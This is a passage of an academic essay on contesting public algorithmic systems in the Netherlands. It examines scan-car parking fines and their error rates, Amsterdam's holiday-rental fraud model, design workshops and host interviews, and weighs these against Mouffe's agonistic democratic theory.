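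For this reason, some officials did not want individual reports to lead directly to changes in a system. Others thought a change was justified if it helped most citizens, whoever had asked for it. Many concluded that developers and civil servants should interpret and weigh the reports. That is a reasonable response to unequal reporting, but it lets the organisation that people are complaining about decide whose complaints to act on.

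Complaints to the city may never reach anyone who can change the software. Amsterdam had a service system linked to its developers' tools, but only human controllers could report faults through it. The city had no way to use residents' feedback to retrain machine learning systems. Some residents emailed development teams directly, and the teams answered, although this was not their job. One official thought that ten similar complaints should make the city think "There might be something wrong so let us look at that". If a supplier provides the system, the city may have to wait for the next tender to impose new requirements, and a tender typically runs for three years.

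All but one of the officials raised democratic control. The executive decides whether to use AI and how a system will carry out a policy, and officials thought the council should debate both. The politicians who commission a system are accountable to voters but often know too little about it to debate it properly, and its builders are not accountable to voters. The city also had no routine for updating existing software when a newly elected council changed policy. A party could therefore win an election and find that the software still applied its opponents' policy, which is a problem for any theory, such as Mouffe's, in which the losing side must have a real chance to win later.

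The study has no evidence from drivers or other residents. Ten of the 17 officials worked in urban innovation and research, mostly on pilots, and all 17 gave first impressions of a short film. The researchers interviewed the officials one at a time, so they never had to defend their views against each other.

### Wrong fines in 2025 and 2026

The film's subject was imaginary, but there are now figures on real disputes over Dutch parking enforcement. At least 40 municipalities use camera cars, which the Dutch call scan cars, to impose an estimated 3 to 5 million fines a year. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens estimated in April 2026 that more than 10 percent of these fines are wrong. It extrapolated from the answers of nine municipalities, where about 10 percent of fines were cancelled after an objection, and assumed that some people who are wrongly fined never object. The authority also concluded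 that scan cars sharply increase the share of wrong fines, but this is less certain, because it conceded elsewhere in the study that its data were too incomplete to compare enforcement with and without scan cars.

Municipalities often judge the process by how accurately the cameras read plates, which can hide the problem. In the authority's example, 1,000 scans lead to 11 fines and two objections, of which the municipality upholds one. If one more driver has a wrong fine but does not object, the system has wronged only 0.2 percent of the drivers it scanned, yet 2 of its 11 fines are wrong. The authority wants municipalities to track this second figure, the false discovery rate:

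false discovery rate = wrong fines / (wrong fines + correct fines)

Amsterdam's own figures for 2025, in Agora Verkehrswende's *Zuverlässigkeit von Scan-Fahrzeugen in Amsterdam (2025)* (2026), show the same contrast. The city carried out about 62 million checks, 1.2 percent of which led to a fine, and puts the reliability of its scan cars at 99.9 percent. But drivers contested 17.7 percent of the fines and the city upheld 63.9 percent of the objections, so it cancelled about 11 of every 100 fines.

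In most of these cases the system had worked as intended. The city attributed 81.1 percent of the successful objections to mistakes by drivers, whose fines it cancelled as a goodwill gesture. Errors in scanning or interpreting the data accounted for 8.4 percent, and errors in the permit database or in transmitting data for 7.6 percent. Fewer than 2 in 100 fines were wrong because of these two kinds of error.

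Even so, the drivers' mistakes are worth studying. They account for nearly 70,000 cancelled fines in one year. If many of those drivers made the same mistake, such as typing the wrong plate number into a parking app, the app may need a better design. An official who handles one appeal at a time can only forgive each mistake. Someone would have to monitor the appeals (L4) to find out whether the mistakes have a common cause.

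Appeals also provide no information about the 82.3 percent of fines that drivers did not contest. Some of those fines may also have been wrong, and reporting inequality suggests that the people who paid them may differ from the people who appealed. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that a municipality can estimate these errors only by checking a sample of uncontested fines. The monitoring in L4 and L5 would need such samples too, or it would mostly reflect the problems of people who are good at appealing.

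Appealing can also be hard on people. Because scan cars check streets often and the letters take days to arrive, one error can lead to many fines. One resident reported a new number plate, but the municipality failed to record it properly. The resident received nine wrong fines and a wheel clamp, and had to object to every fine. In January 2025, seven of the nine municipalities still required people to pay while their objection was pending, though some have since changed this. Five of the nine had some form of circuit breaker, which caps the fines for one car or alerts staff when a car gets many. In the 2022 framework's terms, this is a built-in safeguard, and it helps people who do not know how to object.

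All nine municipalities had a human check the system's results before imposing a fine, but in four of them the reviewers used only photos. The authority cites a report by the broadcaster AT5 that reviewers judge dozens of images a minute. At that speed, it is doubtful that their check adds much.

The study also found that some errors had recurred for years despite residents' continued objections. This would be expected where appeals work but nobody passes on what they show. Six of the nine municipalities had outsourced both enforcement and the handling of objections, and the authority warns that outsourcing can make it harder to respond to unforeseen problems. It advises municipalities to make learning from complaints a permanent part of their work.

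A member of parliament asked the interior minister whether half a million wrong fines a year pointed to a structural problem. Heerma (2026) replied in *beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)* that this was primarily a matter for local government, that people can always object to a fine, and that human review does not rule out errors. The minister also declined to call municipalities to account, because they are responsible for their own parking taxes.

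That leaves the matter to municipal councils. The data protection authority advises councillors to ask how the municipality evaluates its scan cars, what it demands of suppliers and what its audits have found. But only one of the nine municipalities reported carrying out both an internal and an external audit of its scan cars.

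## The Amsterdam holiday-rental model and whether contestability is agonistic

In early 2020 Amsterdam announced a pilot of a system to help its staff decide which homes to investigate for illegal holiday letting. The city restricts holiday letting to keep homes available for residents and to limit nuisance from tourism. When a neighbour or rental platform reported an address, the system would gather data about the residents, the building and any related housing cases. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, would then estimate the probability of fraud, and a technique called SHAP would show how much each feature contributed to the estimate.

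A civil servant would use the report, the score and the SHAP explanation to decide whether to investigate. Inspectors would visit the home, and an enforcement lawyer would decide whether the host had broken the rules. Because people would make all these decisions, Article 22 of the GDPR probably would not have applied.

The city never fully piloted the system. The pandemic interrupted tourism, and new legislation then required hosts to have a permit and a registration number, which made it easier to find illegal lettings by searching rental websites. Two studies have nevertheless used the model as a case, one with designers and one with hosts.

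### Ten designs and three metaphors

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, used the model to test whether agonism could guide designers. They borrowed the idea of a "generative metaphor" from Donald Schön, who argued that seeing a problem as something else suggests both a diagnosis and a remedy. Their metaphor, the Agonistic Arena, presents public AI as a space where people treat conflict as productive. The diagnosis is that people have too few opportunities to oppose one another over these systems. The remedy is to open both a system's design and its individual decisions to dispute, and to keep them easy to revise or reverse.

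The researchers had an information designer draw the 2022 framework's features and the five loops as a comic-style infographic. They ran five three-hour workshops at Dutch design agencies with 18 professional designers. Alfrink introduced contestable AI and the Arena, explained the infographic and described the holiday-rental system. The designers had 33 to 55 minutes to sketch ways of making the system more contestable and produced ten concept designs.

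The researchers drew nine main mechanisms from these designs and traced four to the Arena. They traced three to the "Black Box", a metaphor in which AI is opaque and needs opening up, and two to the "Sovereign", in which people hand social coordination to an all-knowing AI. The counts below include designs that used a mechanism only in part.

| Metaphor | Mechanism | On the infographic? | Designs (of 10) |
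|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Staff and hosts can correct data or scores | Yes | 4 |
| Arena | Hosts can contest a decision and get a human review | Yes | 7 |
| Arena | Penalties depend on the violation and the host's circumstances | No | 4 |
| Arena | The city allows for bias in reports, mostly by adding other data | No | 5 |
| Black Box | The city explains the data and steps behind a decision | Yes | 6 |
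| Black Box | The city publishes how the system works and performs | Yes | 7 |
| Black Box | The city notifies hosts at each stage | No | 4 |
| Sovereign | The city scores every resident once a year | No | 2 |
| Sovereign | The system encourages socially useful letting | No | 3 |

Allowing for bias in reports is an Arena mechanism because it opens the input data to dispute. Neighbours may report each other because of a quarrel, and one design would have given them a way to resolve the quarrel without the city mediating.

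The explanations are a Black Box mechanism. Under most designs, a host would have learned which data and procedures led to a fine, but not why the city considered the decision a good one. The host could check the facts but would have no stated norm to argue against.

The yearly assessment is the clearest example of the Sovereign. Every resident would receive the data held on them, a provisional risk score and the political parties' opinions of the current policy. One designer thought this would be fair because many people do not know the rules. Alfrink and colleagues call it autocratic because nobody could avoid being scored.

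The researchers conclude from four of the nine mechanisms that the Arena is a suitable metaphor for generating designs, but the evidence is weak. The designers had just heard a talk about the Arena, and two of those four mechanisms were on the infographic in front of them. No comparison group worked on the same case without the metaphor, so the study cannot show that the Arena changed what the designers drew. Designers asked only to make the system fairer might also have proposed appeals and lighter penalties for honest mistakes, both of which are compatible with Habermas's views.

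The classification is also open to dispute. Alfrink did the main coding, co-authors partially checked it, and the team describe themselves as advocates of contestability. They assign notifications to the Black Box for lacking two-way dialogue. Yet in one design, a host could use the notification to contest a neighbour's report or offer to make amends, and the city would drop the matter if the neighbour was satisfied. That looks more like an exchange between opponents than the lighter penalties do.

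The designers' omissions are more informative, because they went against the briefing. The infographic also showed people taking part in system development (L2) and policymaking (L3), and staff monitoring appeals for patterns (L4 and L5). Of the ten designs, three included participation in development, two partly included participation in policymaking, and two partly included monitoring. The nine mechanisms include none of these features, although these are the ones that reach beyond a single decision. One designer wanted the city to stress that confrontation was "not really about us versus them", whereas for Mouffe there is no political "us" without a "them". The researchers suggest that their participants may have preferred a fact-based, consensus-seeking kind of democracy.

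### The help that hosts would need

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people whom such a model might flag. All had rented out their homes, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each read a mock letter in which their own city said it had found that their home was being rented out illegally. The letter was a first warning that mentioned a possible penalty of up to 21,750 euros and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They then read an information sheet about the model.

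All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The sheet listed features and numbers, in which the street code added 3.87 to the risk and a field for anonymous reports added 2.5. A host can do little with such a list, and one participant asked the city to skip the numbers and "tell me the things I have actually missed".

The hosts generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen, and many wanted that person to understand AI. Many also asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, because the city would have more power and information than they would. They agreed that correcting the system's mistakes was not their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take.

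Most participants would have dealt with their own case first. Some began to question the system only when they imagined that they had never let their home, since they would find this hard to prove. What participants wanted to question also depended on what they knew. The two who had worked on fairness in AI were ready to challenge how developers had built the model. Most of the others either had no interest in how it worked or were unsure how they would use the information.

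Participants thought challenging the system would be more feasible if people did it together. One imagined a consortium of letter recipients who would discredit the AI, and another imagined a "small nerdy rebellion". Two said they would need to attract the media and make the issue political.

The participants were reacting to an imaginary letter, and all of them had at least a bachelor's degree. A few admitted that they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview, although some raised concerns about the system only after reading it. Real hosts might therefore contest less than the participants did. The study also left out the neighbours who report holiday lettings and people looking for somewhere to live in the city. Both groups have a stake in how strictly the city enforces its rules and may want the opposite of what hosts want.

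### Agreement on procedures

The 2022 framework lets people dispute a system's design as long as they agree on how to settle the dispute. One could object, based on Mouffe's theory that every order rests on power and excludes alternatives, that the same is true of every procedure for contesting an AI system. In the holiday-rental case, the city would decide who may object, to what, and by when. The mock letter gave the host a way to object, but it would not be sent to a family that cannot find a flat.

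Alfrink and colleagues cite a similar criticism of public participation in research from Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, who argue that including the public often becomes an end in itself, on terms set by those in power.

The adversaries in Mouffe's theory accept the procedures through which they fight, so agreement on procedures does not by itself make contestability un-agonistic. It matters more whether people can dispute the procedures too. The political scientists Vivien Lowndes and Marie Paxton titled a 2018 article *Can Agonism Be Institutionalised? Can Institutions Be Agonised?* A city could institutionalise conflict by opening a forum for complaints about its model. To make the forum agonistic, the city would presumably have to let people challenge who sits in it and what they may discuss.

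The Arena partly addresses this, since it is meant to open the norms and procedures behind a system to dispute. But the objection applies again if the officials who run the forum also decide disputes about its rules. An elected council that can overrule those officials is a better answer. That would be participation in policymaking, which the designers mostly ignored.

### Conflict as a means of improvement

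Alfrink and colleagues write that developers can use contestations for "continuous system improvement". Their infographic shows a cycle in which repeated challenges make a system more accountable and legitimate. Here too one can infer an objection from Mouffe, that the operator benefits from the conflict. A host who wins an appeal helps the city build a model that catches hosts more reliably, which she may not want. The city may also gain compliance. Yurrita and colleagues cite research linking people's belief in the legitimacy of public decisions to their willingness to comply and cooperate.

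Supporters can reply that hosts, including those who would never appeal, also benefit when the city makes fewer false accusations. That is a good reply about errors, but people can also disagree about what counts as an improvement. A neighbour kept awake by tourists may want the city to investigate more homes, even if this sometimes bothers an innocent host, and feedback on the model's accuracy cannot settle how much bother is acceptable.

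Kate Crawford's *Can an Algorithm Be Agonistic?* (2016) suggests how improvement and conflict might coexist. Alfrink and colleagues summarise Crawford as holding that properly agonistic algorithmic decision-making is always a temporary stabilisation of power. On this view, the city could improve its model without claiming to have settled the argument about holiday letting. This fits the Arena's requirement that systems be reversible, but it fits less well with a cycle in which legitimacy only increases.

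### Individual appeals and collective adversaries

Some of the criticism comes from within design research at Delft. *People's Compute* (2025) argues that protecting human autonomy requires designing for collectives instead of individuals and looking beyond the contestability of single applications. Mouffe's theory also favors designing for collectives, because her adversaries are always groups.

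Individual remedies can even protect a system from change. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 real disputes in which people made explicit demands of those responsible for AI. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that many people received through Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. State officials made adjustments for individual plaintiffs but resisted auditing or changing the algorithm. The state abandoned the algorithm only after lawsuits and a public outcry.

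The 2022 framework allows group appeals, and the monitoring loops combine many individual appeals. But collecting appeals in a database does not turn the people who made them into a group, because an analyst may notice that 200 hosts have the same complaint without any of the hosts finding out about the others. The consortium that one of Yurrita's participants imagined would be closer to what Mouffe has in mind.

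Yurrita and colleagues suggest that public bodies could fund such collectives, if the collectives stay independent of the organisation whose decisions they contest. They also mention the Contestation Café, a speculative design for a place where people learn to recognise and contest unfair decisions together. The legal philosopher Sylvie Delacroix has proposed "ensemble contestability", meaning features that preserve people's collective ability to contest a system's outputs over the years. All these ideas address the complaint that appeals isolate people. However, hosts who unite over mistaken letters may disband once the city corrects the mistakes. The proposals therefore do not guarantee adversaries in Mouffe's sense, who would also need rival ideas of what the city should do.

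### Refusing the system

Another problem is that participants may dislike every option they are offered, as Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi suggest in the title of their 2020 paper on participatory algorithm design, *What If I Don't Like Any of the Choices?* The Amsterdam workshops show how easily this can happen. The researchers asked designers to make the rental system more contestable, so a proposal to do without the system would not have fitted the assignment.

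In principle, the Arena allows people to refuse AI. Alfrink and colleagues write that agonistic development would let people decide whether to use AI at all, and they cite Hildebrandt's idea that a person could reject being "computed". But a right to refuse depends on someone having the power to switch the system off, and none of the nine mechanisms gives residents that power.

Pi and colleagues found that people often object to the use of AI in a particular setting, however well it performs. In 2020, students in the UK forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that assigned A-level grades. The harm was immediate, the government was clearly responsible, and teachers' assessments offered an alternative. Google employees protested against Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government, but failed because the contract prevented Google from withdrawing its services. Opponents of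 facial recognition in São Paulo's metro faced the argument that abandoning the system would cost more than keeping it. Pi and colleagues conclude that even a visible coalition may fail when the harm lies in the future and the coalition's demands threaten an institution's core interests.

The sample consists of well-documented cases from the press, academic studies and a database of AI incidents, so it probably underrepresents disputes that an ordinary complaints procedure resolved quietly. Still, the students won through protest and publicity, without waiting for individual appeals.

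A defender of contestable design could say that this is no failing, since people who want to abolish a system can still go to the council, the courts or the street. That division of labour is fair unless the contestation channel obstructs those other routes. Pi and colleagues found that institutions often restrict how people can challenge them or make small concessions to avoid larger ones. This suggests that a good appeals procedure might serve the same purpose. When a member of parliament asked about wrong parking fines, the Dutch interior minister replied, among other things, that people can always object. The holiday-rental model fell out of favour because of a pandemic and a change in the law, neither of which came through a contestation channel.

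### How the programme states its politics

By 2024, Alfrink and colleagues had taken the political position that designers should oppose the Sovereign, regard the Black Box as insufficient and embrace the Arena. They call the Black Box "postpolitical" because it reduces a conflict to a lack of information, and they link the Sovereign to an antipolitical wish to leave decisions to a machine.

In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) give transparency a larger role. They call it meaningful if developers can technically produce it, it connects to people's lives and it makes action possible. Their examples include Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs that kept workers from sharing information about the people who hired them. Researchers created Turkopticon, which let workers communicate and exposed employers who behaved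 badly, so workers could act together to get better jobs. This partial transparency helped create the kind of group that an agonistic conflict needs.

*People's Compute* moves further away from the design of appeals. It calls for attention to actual power relations and to the infrastructure that determines which AI applications are possible. Designers would become "embedded accomplices" who help communities build and govern technology for themselves. An accomplice takes sides, which a city official running an appeals procedure cannot easily do.

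*Designing AI for Autonomy as a Political Project* (Leapfroglog, 2026) is based on a talk Alfrink gave in March 2026 at a seminar hosted by the Dutch data protection authority. It starts from autonomy, the effective capacity to govern one's own life, which requires beliefs free from manipulation and the ability to act on them. Although the title calls this a political project, a liberal or a follower of Habermas could also start from autonomy. Mouffe starts from groups, and anyone who starts from individual autonomy still has to explain why protecting it requires collective adversaries as well as better appeal procedures.
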